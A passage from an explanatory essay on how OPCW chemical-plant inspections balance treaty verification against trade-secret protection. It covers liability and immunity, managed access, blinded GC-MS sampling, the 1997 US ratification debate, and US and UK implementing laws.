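Immunity from lawsuits is a separate obstacle. Dojas points out that an organisation can be immune and still be responsible for the damage it causes, in which case it should settle claims by other means. The OPCW's agreement with the Netherlands requires it to provide ways of settling private-law disputes and disputes involving staff whose immunity it has not waived. It has a tribunal for employees and arbitration for contractors, but neither is meant for a company whose recipe has leaked.

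Some national courts have refused to recognise an organisation's immunity when the claimant had no adequate alternative. Dojas thinks a court could do this to the OPCW, but that it's unlikely. He cites a 2012 judgment in which the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in a case brought by relatives of people killed in the Srebrenica massacre. A court that upheld immunity in that case is unlikely to lift it over lost profits.

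The exemption makes practical sense. Member governments fund the OPCW, and a $50 million award would take a large share of its annual budget. Either the OPCW would have to cut back inspections, or countries with hardly any chemical industry would help pay for one company's loss. A government that wanted to obstruct inspections could file a claim after each one. Inspectors who feared lawsuits might look less closely, and a trial could expose more of the company's secrets.

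The OPCW chooses, trains and supervises its inspectors, while the company does not choose which of them visits its plant, so it seems unfair for the company to bear the loss. Making the OPCW liable would also give it a financial reason to be careful. It already has a strong reason, since it could lose the trust of the whole industry if one sale of a trade secret were proven. But fear of scandal is probably less effective at preventing small acts of carelessness that anyone is unlikely to trace.

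Protecting the OPCW from unlimited claims is therefore reasonable, but that doesn't justify leaving the company without compensation. Governments could pay into a fund with a limit on each claim, or buy insurance, and use the Confidentiality Commission's findings to decide how much a company had lost. The OPCW already requires staff who own or drive cars to have liability insurance for injuries and property damage. Insurance against leaks would be harder to price, because a recipe can be worth very little or hundreds of millions of dollars. Without such a scheme, a company's chance of recovering its loss from public funds depends on the country where it operates.

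## How a plant inspection protects trade secrets, from 1997

A company may never recover its loss from a leaked trade secret, so it has good reason to control what inspectors learn. OPCW inspectors have visited chemical plants since 1997, and the rules for these visits offer some protection at almost every step. The ink maker that blends 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is a useful example because its factory is a Schedule 2 site, and few commercial plants are inspected more closely.

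### How the rules vary between plants

Inspectors generally have more time and wider access where the chemicals are more dangerous. Most of the rules below come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the row on how far back inspectors look describes UK practice.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other chemical production facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 24 hours before the team enters the country | 48 hours before it reaches the site | 120 hours before it reaches the site | 120 hours before it reaches the site |
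| Maximum length | No fixed limit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Access to records | Yes | Yes, to check quantities and possible diversion | If both sides agree that it would help | If both sides agree that it would help |
| Period checked (UK) | Last three years and the current one | Last three years and the current one | Last year and the current one | Last year and the current one |
| Facility agreement | Required | Normal, unless both sides agree to do without | Only if the government asks | Only if the government asks |
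| Sampling | Allowed | Inspectors "shall" sample | Inspectors "may" sample | Inspectors "may" sample |

The two right-hand columns are nearly identical because the treaty's text on unlisted chemicals largely repeats its text on Schedule 3. Companies in these categories may have to show inspectors more than the table suggests. For example, the UK government tells Schedule 3 producers to expect a full mass balance.

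### Choosing the plant and the inspectors

When the Technical Secretariat selects Schedule 2 sites to inspect, it considers how toxic the chemicals are, how much of them the site stores and can make, and how easily someone could convert the equipment to make weapons. Under guidelines from 2007, a low-risk site was likely to be inspected twice in ten years and a high-risk site three or four times. The treaty allows at most two inspections a year at a site and requires the OPCW to keep the exact date unpredictable.

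The ink maker's government can influence who inspects the plant, but it has to act early. The Technical Secretariat sends every government a list of proposed inspectors, with their nationalities, ranks, qualifications and work experience. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government has 30 days after acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it, and anyone it doesn't reject in that time counts as accepted. A later objection takes effect only after 30 days. If rejections leave too few inspectors, the Director-General must refer the problem to the Executive Council.

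A government's right to reject inspectors could keep out one who used to work for a rival ink maker. But the company usually learns its inspectors' names when the OPCW announces the visit, which is too late to change the team. Someone would have to check the full list of inspectors in advance, and the OPCW sends it only to governments. A rejection also covers the entire country, so a government cannot keep an inspector out of one factory and admit her to the rest.

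### What a facility agreement settles

A newly declared Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold should receive its first inspection within a year. During that visit, the inspectors draft a facility agreement, unless both sides agree that the site doesn't need one. The government and the OPCW then have 90 days to conclude it, based on a standard model.

The agreement specifies how often and how thoroughly the OPCW will inspect. It also identifies the areas inspectors may enter and sets rules for storing papers on site, consulting records, using instruments, and taking and analysing samples. The ink maker might want the agreement to require inspectors to sample the thiodiglycol tank rather than the finished ink, but the company would have to persuade its government to ask for this.

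An agreement lets the company argue its case in a meeting room, where it has time to think, rather than on the factory floor. But an agreement cannot help during the first inspection, when the inspectors know least about the site and probably ask the most questions. The ink maker's government has decided to do without an agreement, so the treaty's general rules apply.

### From the telephone call to the factory gate

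The Director-General notifies the government, which must acknowledge the message within an hour. In the UK, the National Authority telephones the company immediately, then confirms in writing who is coming and what they will want to see.

The ink maker's manager has two days to collect the records, find a room for the inspectors and put away papers unrelated to thiodiglycol. A manager who was cheating could use that time to move a few drums, but it would be harder to falsify several years of accounts or remove every trace of a chemical from the pipes.

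Officials from the National Authority meet the inspectors at the airport. The team leader hands them the inspection mandate, written instructions from the Director-General that set the limits of the visit. The officials compare the team's equipment with an approved list and can exclude anything that does not match. This check makes it harder to bring in an instrument that records more than the inspection requires.

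The officials then escort the team to the factory, normally within 12 hours of its arrival. The UK sends two officials and a technical adviser from Porton Down, its defence laboratory. Under *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority, some escorts arrive a day or two early to learn the site's own confidentiality rules. This seems a sensible use of the notice period, since escorts can do little to protect secret machines they can't identify.

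### The briefing and the tour

The inspectors arrive knowing how much thiodiglycol the factory declared but very little about how it makes ink, because companies do not declare their manufacturing processes. The manager therefore begins by briefing them on the site, its activities and its safety rules. The treaty allows up to three hours for this, but the UK government finds that one hour is usually enough.

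The briefing is also the manager's best chance to point out what is sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The UK government recommends giving the inspectors copies of the slides, along with site maps, brochures and organisation charts. The company should check these beforehand, because a slide about next year's products, for example, would reveal a secret the inspectors had not asked for.

The inspectors may then ask for a tour before settling their plan, which lists the areas they want to see and in what order. They discuss the plan with the escorts and the manager, and can change it later. They often split into two groups, one for the plant and one for the paperwork, so a small company needs enough knowledgeable staff to accompany both.

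The treaty lists the areas that inspectors may visit at a Schedule 2 plant, from where the chemical is delivered to where waste is handled. The list includes storage areas, feed lines, control equipment and the outside of the reaction vessels. At the ink factory, inspectors could look at the thiodiglycol tank, the scales and the blending vessels. They may not operate equipment, but they can ask staff to do so. Staff also take any photographs that the inspectors request, and each side keeps a copy.

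### Covers, blank screens and random choices

Some of the factory's secrets will be in plain view along this route. The ink maker can protect them through managed access, which means limiting what inspectors see while giving them enough to check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the main measures in its rules on challenge inspections:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- covering displays, stored goods, computers and other equipment
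- logging off computers and switching off instruments that display data
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present
- letting inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of items inside one, instead of seeing everything
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of a site

The UK government also offers companies all of these measures in routine inspections, except the limit on sample analysis, which works differently there. The ink maker could blank the panel that shows its mixing temperature, cover a new dye machine, and let the inspectors choose three of its 12 filing cabinets to inspect.

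A random choice works because the company cannot predict it, but the method is better at finding widespread fraud than a single hidden file. If the company keeps false invoices in only one of the 12 cabinets, inspectors who open three have a 25 per cent chance of finding them. If it spreads the invoices over four cabinets, the chance rises to about 75 per cent.

The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routinely covering things makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. If inspectors question a cover, the company could lift part of it to show that the machine underneath is not a reactor.

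Other rules apply only to challenge inspections, where a government may get as little as 12 hours' notice and the accusation is much more serious. The government can dispute the boundary of the area under inspection. At an undeclared site, it may wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before letting them in. It must allow "the greatest degree of access" but can take account of national security and its constitution's limits on searches. Meanwhile, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles other than private cars.

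The treaty also bars nationals of the accusing and accused countries from challenge inspection teams. Its general rules don't do this for routine inspections, so a government worried about an inspector's nationality has to object in advance.

### Records and questions

After the tour, the inspectors compare the declaration with the original records and work out a mass balance for the thiodiglycol. They probably don't need the price of the ink or the names and amounts of its other ingredients, so the manager can ask to cover those entries. If the records are electronic, an employee can operate the accounting system and show only the relevant records.

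The manager has to be careful about how much he withholds, because in the UK a company can be prosecuted for refusing sufficient access or failing to keep adequate records. The right to protect secrets does not excuse a company for missing records, such as lost invoices.

Inspectors can interview anyone who works at the factory, with a government official present. An inspector might ask the blending supervisor why the March batches used more thiodiglycol than usual, which is clearly relevant. If she then asks which supplier sells the company its cheapest pigment, the official can object. If the team leader insists that the question matters, the inspectors must submit it to the government in writing. They can also record a refusal to answer in their report.

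The inspectors work in a room that they lock and seal whenever they leave it. They can contact headquarters in The Hague throughout the visit and may use codes, whereas in the French trial of 1989 someone from the plant checked every outside communication. The UK government tells companies to expect the inspectors to send a situation report every evening. The company can check papers before the team leaves, but some information may already have reached headquarters by then.

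### How inspectors analyse a sample

Inspectors cannot tell from records and tours what is inside a closed vessel, so they may ask for a sample to check for scheduled chemicals that the company has not declared. They choose where to sample, and an employee normally takes the sample while they and the escorts watch. In the procedure the OPCW described around 2014, a typical sample of an organic liquid is only 5 millilitres. The inspectors divide it into eight portions, give one to the government, use two for tests on site and keep five in case outside laboratories need them.

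The main instrument combines gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. A chemist usually starts by extracting the compounds of interest into a solvent. The gas chromatograph heats a small amount of this solution until it becomes vapour, and a stream of gas carries it through a long, narrow tube with a coated inner wall. Compounds that cling to the coating take longer to pass through, so the mixture's components emerge one after another.

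The time each component takes to pass through the instrument helps chemists identify it. Because this time varies between instruments, chemists convert it into a retention index, which compares it with the times of known reference compounds.

Each component then enters the mass spectrometer, where a beam of electrons breaks its molecules into electrically charged fragments. The instrument sorts these by mass, producing a pattern called a mass spectrum that helps identify the compound. Further software separates the patterns of components that emerge at almost the same time. The method can detect a compound at roughly one part per million, or a gram in a tonne.

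Finally, the computer compares the results with the OPCW Central Analytical Database, a reference collection of spectra and retention indices. Around 2014, it had data on more than 5,000 compounds. An identification is convincing only if both the fragment pattern and the retention index match an entry.

### Software that hides the other ingredients

An instrument this sensitive could reveal much of the ink maker's recipe. In "open" mode, the inspectors see a peak for every component the instrument detects. They can look up unfamiliar peaks in large commercial libraries of spectra, which include many ordinary industrial chemicals.

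Before the treaty took effect, experts working for the Preparatory Commission decided that the OPCW's instruments must be able to record relevant chemicals while suppressing information about everything else. McGuire and Martin's *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis* (1997) describes software being developed for this purpose at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The work was unfinished when they presented it in 1996.

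In the OPCW's "blinded" mode, the software reports only matches with the OPCW database. Suppose a sample from the ink factory contains thiodiglycol, three ordinary solvents and a new preservative that competitors would like to copy. An open analysis could show all five chemicals, but a blinded one should report only the thiodiglycol, so the inspectors would not learn that the preservative exists.

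The instrument still measures the whole mixture before the software searches it, so the company must trust the software to hide the rest. The portions of the sample still contain the preservative. If inspectors send them away, the treaty requires at least two OPCW-approved laboratories to analyse them, and each could find every ingredient, so companies have a strong interest in keeping samples at the plant. The treaty calls for analysis on site where possible, and at Schedule 3 and unlisted plants inspectors need the government's agreement to send samples elsewhere. US law forbids sending samples abroad.

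### The first industrial samples, 2006 to 2008

The treaty says that inspectors "shall" take samples at Schedule 2 plants, but the OPCW did not begin doing so regularly until September 2006, more than nine years after the treaty took effect. The OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-up Period* (2008) covers the first 13 inspections, each in a different country. The OPCW chose plants that made products in batches or used the same equipment for several products, because such plants could more easily make something undeclared. As a precondition, it promised to take samples only inside the declared plant.

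The inspectors found no sign that any of the plants was making, processing or consuming undeclared scheduled chemicals. All 13 inspections finished within the normal 96 hours, although three sites were so small that the chemists had to work in a laboratory up to two hours' drive away. Sampling typically increased a team from three people to five and added about €15,000 to the cost. The OPCW also gave five days' notice rather than two, partly because it had to ship the instruments, and the longer notice would have given a plant that was cheating more time to clean up.

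Eleven of the 13 inspections used open mode. The OPCW concluded that most of the governments no longer saw it as a threat to business secrets. That is plausible, but the figure does not show what the companies thought. The OPCW had also argued that open mode makes it easier to clear up an ambiguous result, and a company might rather reveal an ingredient than have its government face questions about a suspected weapons chemical.

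The OPCW removed the commercial libraries from the instrument's computer because some governments remained uneasy about them. Inspectors can reinstall them for an open analysis if the host government agrees.

The United States objected to the OPCW's reasons for sampling rather than to the instruments. It had hosted one of the 13 inspections, in November 2007, and its officials questioned the purpose and scope of the test. A leaked diplomatic cable from October 2008, which the New Zealand news site Scoop reproduced as *Cablegate*, describes the disagreement. The United States wanted inspectors to give a reason specific to the site and to consider less intrusive methods first. The OPCW replied that the treaty's instruction to sample was reason enough.

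The treaty's wording favors the OPCW, since it uses "shall" for Schedule 2 and only "may" for the less dangerous categories. But inspectors must still use the least intrusive effective method, which supports the American position on how many samples they take and from where. The OPCW took only one to three samples per inspection in this period but said that the number would eventually have to rise to make the method more credible.

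### False matches and missing chemicals

By October 2008, the OPCW had taken samples at 18 Schedule 2 inspections. It told the United States that the instrument had found matches with the database in 11 of them. One involved an undeclared scheduled chemical. The other ten were false positives, in which the computer wrongly matched a harmless compound to one in the database.

Inspectors resolved eight of the ten cases by looking more closely at the spectra or retention indices. For example, a solvent's fragments might resemble those of a nerve agent precursor, but if the solvent has a retention index of 1,420 and the precursor 1,150, they cannot be the same compound. In the other two, they got the host government's agreement to consult a commercial library.

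Inspectors explained all of the false matches, which occurred in more than half of the inspections. The greater risk for a company is that explaining a false match reveals a secret. At the time, inspectors could use a commercial library only in open mode, so a company that had insisted on blinded analysis might have had to allow open analysis to show that a match was false. The OPCW was developing a blinded mode that could consult such a library and expected to have it in 2009. Around 2014, its laboratory still warned that restricted analysis could prevent chemists from fully identifying a sample's contents.

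A correct match can also have an innocent explanation. Several early inspections detected traces of chemicals that were listed in the database but were expected by-products of the plant's legitimate process. The test did not measure quantities, so it could not by itself distinguish an impurity from a product. To account for a by-product, company staff may have to explain the reaction that produces it, which may be the information they most want to protect.

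The opposite problem arises when the database does not contain a scheduled chemical. The schedules cover whole families of compounds, and nobody has recorded a spectrum for every member. At one of the first 13 inspections, the database had no data on three of the four Schedule 2 chemicals the plant had declared. A chemist working in open mode might notice an unfamiliar peak and identify it, but in blinded mode the software would hide an undeclared weapons precursor that was missing from the database, just as it hides the ink maker's preservative. This is the most serious weakness of blinded analysis, and only a better database or wider access to the results would reduce it.

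Adding spectra to the database takes time. Expert evaluators have to agree that a new spectrum is valid before the Director-General proposes it to the Executive Council for approval (OPCW, 2024). Governments therefore have the final say over what a blinded instrument can recognise. Scientific advisers wrote in the OPCW's 2015 report *Verification* that governments' reluctance to accept and pay for new methods and reference data had slowed progress. They also identified a gap in testing for ricin and saxitoxin, the two toxins in Schedule 1.

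### The findings and the government's comments

Within 24 hours of finishing their work, the inspectors give the government and the company their preliminary findings, with a list of any samples and documents they want to take away. In the UK, the company sees a draft first and can correct mistakes, ask the inspectors to remove sensitive business information, and agree the report's classification with them. The government's representative countersigns the final version, but the signature shows only that he has read it.

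Before the inspectors leave, UK officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking any documents without the company's consent. The treaty makes inspectors' papers inviolable, like a diplomat's, so this check presumably depends on their cooperation.

Back in The Hague, the team leader discusses the findings with supervisors and may revise the report. The treaty gives the inspectors ten days to complete the final version, which they send to the government. Any written comments from the government become an annex to the report, and both must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2021) gives companies at least seven working days to send their own comments, but the government decides what to pass on.

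Small discrepancies are common. If the ink maker has declared an outdated address, the inspectors note it and the company corrects the address in its next declaration. If the company has left out a plant or badly misstated its use of thiodiglycol, the report lists an "issue requiring further attention", and the government has to submit a corrected declaration. Once everything has been clarified, the Director-General closes the inspection with a letter to the government.

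## How the United States opened its plants, 1997 to 2000

In 1984, the United States had called for inspections without a right of refusal. In April 1997, it had still not ratified the treaty, which was due to take effect on the 29th. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Opponents doubted that the treaty would catch cheats. They also argued that inspectors would steal companies' trade secrets and search their private property in violation of the Constitution.

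### The Senate debate

On 15 April the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard from businesses on both sides. Its chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed the treaty. Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, brought a letter of support from his board, which included executives of Dow, DuPont and Monsanto. He said that protecting business information had been the industry's top priority in the negotiations and that the industry had succeeded. The companies also risked losing sales if the United States did not join, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. In a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned that the industry could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in exports.

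Helms objected that the association spoke for only a fraction of the affected businesses, which he said numbered at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat and a supporter of the treaty, said there were about 2,000, most of which would only have to fill in a short form. By his count, 11 facilities came under Schedule 1, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2 and about 100 under Schedule 3. As many as 1,800 companies made enough unlisted organic chemicals to have to report them. The treaty allows at most 20 inspections a year of Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals combined, so the average plant in these two groups had roughly a 1 in 95 chance of a visit in any year.

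Some of the opposition was based on mistakes. The oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock expected to spend up to $500,000 a year on reports about chemicals such as chlorine and ammonia, which are not on the schedules. Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings and did not let even his equipment suppliers into his plants, was delaying an expansion because he feared inspectors. Biden said that Spears would face no inspections. This was true of routine inspections, but a challenge inspection can go anywhere.

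Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, had a better argument. Dixie made no scheduled chemicals, but it could be inspected because of the unscheduled ones it made. Johnson explained that a producer of a bulk chemical such as ethylene has little to hide, because anyone can license the technology. Dixie made small batches using methods it had developed, and an inspector watching one of its reactors could learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time. Biden admitted that he would worry too in Johnson's place. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department answered that inspectors would not visit plants like Dixie's for at least three years, and the department would first work out a facility agreement to keep them away from sensitive areas.

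Johnson's distinction may explain some of the enthusiasm of the big producers, which had less to lose from inspections. But the small speciality manufacturers' association, with over 260 members, also supported ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Sterling Chemicals appeared on both sides at the same hearing. One executive had signed the letter that Webber brought, while another had written to Helms that giving a foreign team "almost unlimited access" to the company's processes was unacceptable.

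Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a former arms control official, gave the most technical evidence. In mock inspections, US government chemists had analysed samples from two chemical plants with the type of instrument that OPCW inspectors would use. At one plant they could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production ended. At the other, soil and water from outside the buildings revealed the product and some details of how the plant made it. Bailey added that traces of a sample stay in the instrument even after thorough cleaning. A company could solve this problem by buying and keeping the contaminated parts, which she estimated would cost about $15,000 per inspection. She also said that an inspector could collect air in a device disguised as a ballpoint pen. Companies have no similar remedy for that, although a spy would still have to get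 onto the right inspection team.

Bailey also saw a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and a criminal search warrant requires probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. A country that requests a challenge inspection does not have to show probable cause, and it may wait until 12 hours before the inspectors land to name the exact site. A company that refused entry might therefore win in court, and other countries could then feel free to refuse inspections too.

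On the Senate floor, Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, argued that inspections would reveal too little. He quoted a 1993 intelligence estimate, reproduced in the Congressional Record (1997), that a determined government could thwart a challenge inspection by exploiting the treaty's delays and its rules on managed access. The treaty's opponents also argued that inspections would reveal too much. Both objections can be true, but their remedies conflict, because any protection given to an American company is also available to a foreign government that is cheating.

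The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions and had dropped five others that would have prevented the president from ratifying. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to implement all 28.

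### What the Senate demanded

The conditions bind the US president, not the OPCW. Condition 16 of the resolution adopted by the U.S. Senate (1997) requires the president to notify Congress within 30 days if he finds persuasive information that an OPCW employee wilfully disclosed an American company's confidential business information and caused a financial loss. He then has 270 days to certify that the Director-General has waived the employee's immunity. If he cannot, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution to the OPCW's regular budget until the Director-General waives immunity or the company is satisfied with the outcome. The same penalty applies if the breach involves both the OPCW and a State Party and the Confidentiality Commission has not been set up to consider it.

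This gave the United States some leverage over a decision that the treaty leaves to the Director-General. Another condition capped the regular US contribution at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, so the amount at stake was initially up to $12.5 million a year, a large sum for the OPCW. But the threat applies only to deliberate leaks, and carrying it out could also hurt the United States. A country loses its vote in the OPCW when its arrears exceed what it owed for the previous two years, which would happen after a little over four years of paying half.

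Four other conditions affected companies directly:

- Condition 3 required the OPCW to have an independent oversight office that would check every year how it stored confidential information. Half of the US contribution depended on this too, after the first year.
- Condition 18 required the president to certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad.
- Condition 21 said that a Defense Department agency should be able to help a plant prepare for inspection if the owner agreed.
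- Condition 28 required a warrant whenever a company withheld consent: an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, and a criminal one, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection.

The law that implemented the treaty later gave the president the power to refuse an inspection, which none of the 28 conditions had done.

### Consent or a warrant

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* became law on 21 October 1998. As an example of its effect, the ink maker that blends thiodiglycol could be in Texas instead. When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the State Department, the US National Authority, should notify the company in writing within six hours or as soon as possible afterwards. The notice gives the inspectors' names and the reason for choosing the plant.

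The government must then ask for the ink maker's consent, which the company may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If it does, officials apply to a judge for an administrative warrant. They must show, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW selected it by the proper procedure, and that it has not already had more than one routine inspection that year. If the application meets these requirements, the judge must issue the warrant promptly, usually without hearing the company, so refusing consent to a routine inspection gains the ink maker little beyond a judge's review of the application.

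After that, anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day and, if convicted, up to a year in prison.

For a challenge inspection, however, the judge has to find probable cause. The Act requires officials to pass on whatever evidence the accusing country has supplied, but it cannot make that country supply any. Bailey's problem therefore remains. If the evidence is weak and the company refuses entry, the government may be unable to let the inspectors in and would then have to offer them some other proof.

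### Who comes along, and what they may see

An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforce pollution and workplace safety laws, may not. Sterling Chemicals had worried that they would use the visit to look for violations of their own rules. The Act reduces that risk by keeping them out of the plant, but does not eliminate it, because it also tells the government to share inspection information with other federal agencies to enforce "this Act or any other law".

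The treaty gives nearly all its rights to governments, and the Act passes several of them on to companies. The ink maker is entitled to a facility agreement unless it and the OPCW agree that they don't need one. The owner of a Schedule 3 plant, or one that makes unlisted chemicals, can insist on an agreement, as Johnson would have wanted for Dixie. Owners can help prepare the US position for the negotiations and, as far as possible, observe them. The agreement must list which areas, equipment and records are open to inspection and which are off limits.

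Unless the treaty requires otherwise, inspections may not cover financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data, or sales and marketing data other than shipment data. The owner decides who takes a sample, and no sample may leave the country for analysis.

The Act also exempts companies from reporting, or accepting routine inspections for, substances that contain less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The 80 per cent limit is generous compared with the proposed international threshold of 30 per cent that Biden mentioned when he reassured businesses in April 1997.

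Finally, the president may refuse a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if the inspection might threaten national security. Read literally, this covers routine inspections of commercial plants as well as challenge inspections.

### Keeping the information secret

A competitor or journalist might request a company's information from government files under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. The 1998 Act exempts confidential business information from such requests, and defines it broadly enough to include chemical structures, operating methods and the quantities a plant uses. The government can still share this information with the OPCW and other States Parties as the treaty provides, with committees of Congress, and with agencies and courts that enforce the law.

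The government must also release information when it decides that doing so is in the national interest. In that case the company normally gets at least 30 days' notice and can ask for a hearing, but the government makes the decision.

A current or former federal official who knowingly discloses protected information without permission can go to prison for up to five years. Congress extended these rules to the OPCW's staff. The United States could therefore prosecute an inspector, but only if the Director-General waived the inspector's immunity or the immunity did not apply.

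### How a company can claim its losses

The OPCW does not pay for its employees' leaks, so the Act makes the US government liable instead. It builds on the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. If an inspector's conduct under the treaty deprives a company of a trade secret, the Act treats that conduct as an action of the United States for a public purpose. The company can then sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. It can also sue in an ordinary federal court for a tort, a wrongful act that causes harm. In either case, the government may not plead sovereign immunity, the doctrine that a government cannot be sued without its consent.

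If the plant with the $50 million catalyst recipe were in the United States, its owner would first have to give the State Department a year's notice of a claim for the taking of its property. During that year, American diplomats would seek redress, for example by pressing for an investigation in The Hague. If that failed, the company would go to court with the inspector's e-mail as evidence. It would need to make only a prima facie case that an inspector or other OPCW official had taken or disclosed the information without permission. The government would then have to disprove the claim.

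This rule would matter even more without the e-mail. The court must consider, among other factors, whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. A company whose rival suddenly adopts the same catalyst therefore has some evidence, although the rival may have developed it independently. The court would also have to value the recipe, which might be worth less than the $50 million in lost profits.

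The main gap is leaks by other governments. If an official in a foreign ministry sells data the OPCW shared with that ministry, no OPCW employee has done anything wrong, so the company probably cannot use this procedure.

After paying, the US government is supposed to recover the money. It can seek compensation in international tribunals and in the courts of the inspector's home country. If that country directed the inspector and refuses to pay, the Attorney General can sue it in Washington. Companies may also sue the foreign buyers of their secrets.

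| Who is punished | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector | The US government has had to pay because of the inspector's conduct | At least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets and no loans from US banks |
| A foreign company or individual | It knowingly helped or encouraged the leak | The same |
| A foreign government | The president finds persuasive information that it knowingly helped or encouraged the leak | At least five years without US arms, most aid or bank credit, unless the president waives this for national security |
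| People involved in the leak or in trading the secrets, and their spouses and young children | Depends on their role | No US visas |

Sanctions on the first three can end early if someone repays the United States in full. The sanctions are severe, so a foreign company with American customers would have good reason to settle. They would matter much less to an inspector who has no American assets and does not want to visit the country.

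There seems to be no published case of a company claiming compensation under the Act. The president's yearly report to Congress must name anyone who claims to have lost trade secrets in an inspection, but part of the report is classified. Nobody had taken a dispute to the Confidentiality Commission by 2016, which is some further evidence that no large claim was paid, since the US government would probably have considered going to the Commission before paying one.

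### Three years without industry inspections

Chemical plants in the United States did not open to inspectors upon ratification. The Senate and the House both passed an implementing bill in 1997, but the House attached an unrelated provision just before Congress went into recess. The Senate did not vote on the amended bill, and it died. The arms control analyst Amy Smithson wrote in "Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, early 1998) that the United States was therefore not in full compliance with the treaty. Chemical companies were willing to report and to admit inspectors, but they had no rules for doing so.

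Inspectors visited American military sites, including the plants destroying chemical weapons in Utah and on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, but inspections of US chemical companies were delayed until 2000. The Act passed almost 18 months after the treaty took effect. The president then had to choose the agencies that would write the regulations, and those agencies had to write them.

Other countries also fell behind. Smithson counted roughly 30 members, out of more than 100, that had not filed their first declarations, but few of them had a chemical industry comparable in size to that of the United States. In the summer of 1997, the United States and Japan were also withholding funds, and the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, warned members that he would soon have to stop all inspections.

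Other governments had good reason to resent this, because companies in countries that had passed their laws on time were admitting inspectors and bearing the costs while their American competitors were not. The delay also made it harder for the United States to press others to comply. Russia, for instance, wanted to exempt former weapons plants that it had converted to civilian use, and Smithson expected other members to insist on full access. The United States could less easily make that demand while its own chemical plants were closed to inspectors.

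### The British alternative

Britain passed its law, the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a year before the treaty took effect. Under the Act, a minister signs an authorisation that names the inspectors and describes the area they will inspect. The inspection needs neither the company's consent nor a judge's approval. Police officers can use reasonable force to assist it, and no court may question the authorisation until the inspection is over.

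| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to enter | The company's consent or a judge's warrant | A minister's authorisation |
| National power to refuse an inspection | The president, on national security grounds | None in the inspection provisions |
| Penalty for obstruction | Up to $25,000 a day, a criminal fine or a year in prison | A fine |
| Samples sent abroad | Forbidden | No ban in the inspection provisions |
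| Wrongful disclosure | Up to five years in prison, for federal officials and OPCW staff | Up to two years in prison, for anyone |
| Money for companies | Compensation for stolen secrets | The minister may reimburse expenses connected with an inspection |

British law gives inspectors easier access and companies less help if something goes wrong. Its secrecy rule is broader in one way, because it protects any information about a particular business, confidential or not, and binds everyone who obtains it through the treaty. But the protection lasts only as long as the business does. If the ink maker closed down and later sold its recipe, the Act would no longer stop an official from revealing it.

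The United States and Canada both require warrants. Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* calls for one when an owner refuses entry.

### Did the exceptions weaken the treaty?

Smithson thought that Congress was undermining its own achievement. The treaty obliges every member to accept challenge inspections anywhere on its territory, so a presidential right to refuse one directly contradicts it. She also argued that inspectors would rarely need to send a sample abroad, but that when they did, the analysis could be crucial in deciding whether a country had cheated. She expected other governments to copy both exceptions and use them against American requests. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported that other supporters of the treaty called these sections "treaty-breaking" and lobbied to change them.

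But without concessions the United States might not have ratified the treaty, and Smithson herself believed that its absence would have seriously undermined the treaty. The vote gives some support to the case for concessions, since ratification would have failed if eight of the 74 senators in favour had switched. Nobody can tell how many would have done so if any single condition had been dropped. Still, a two-thirds majority is hard to assemble, and the conditions on samples and warrants answered objections that opponents had raised for weeks.

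The warrant rule is the easiest to defend. The treaty lets a government take account of constitutional limits on searches during a challenge inspection, and judges approve routine visits almost automatically. The sample ban helps companies keep their recipes secret, but if inspectors suspected an American plant of making a nerve agent, other governments would have to rely on tests in American laboratories and might not believe a negative result.

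The president's power to refuse inspections is much harder to justify. The Senate had already approved the treaty without it, although some members of Congress may have wanted it in return for passing the 1998 Act. Smithson pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules as they stood. Managed access could already protect secrets without shutting inspectors out entirely. The damage so far is mostly potential, because no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. But if the United States requests one, the accused government can cite the American law when it refuses.

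## The record of inspections and leaks, 1997 to 2026

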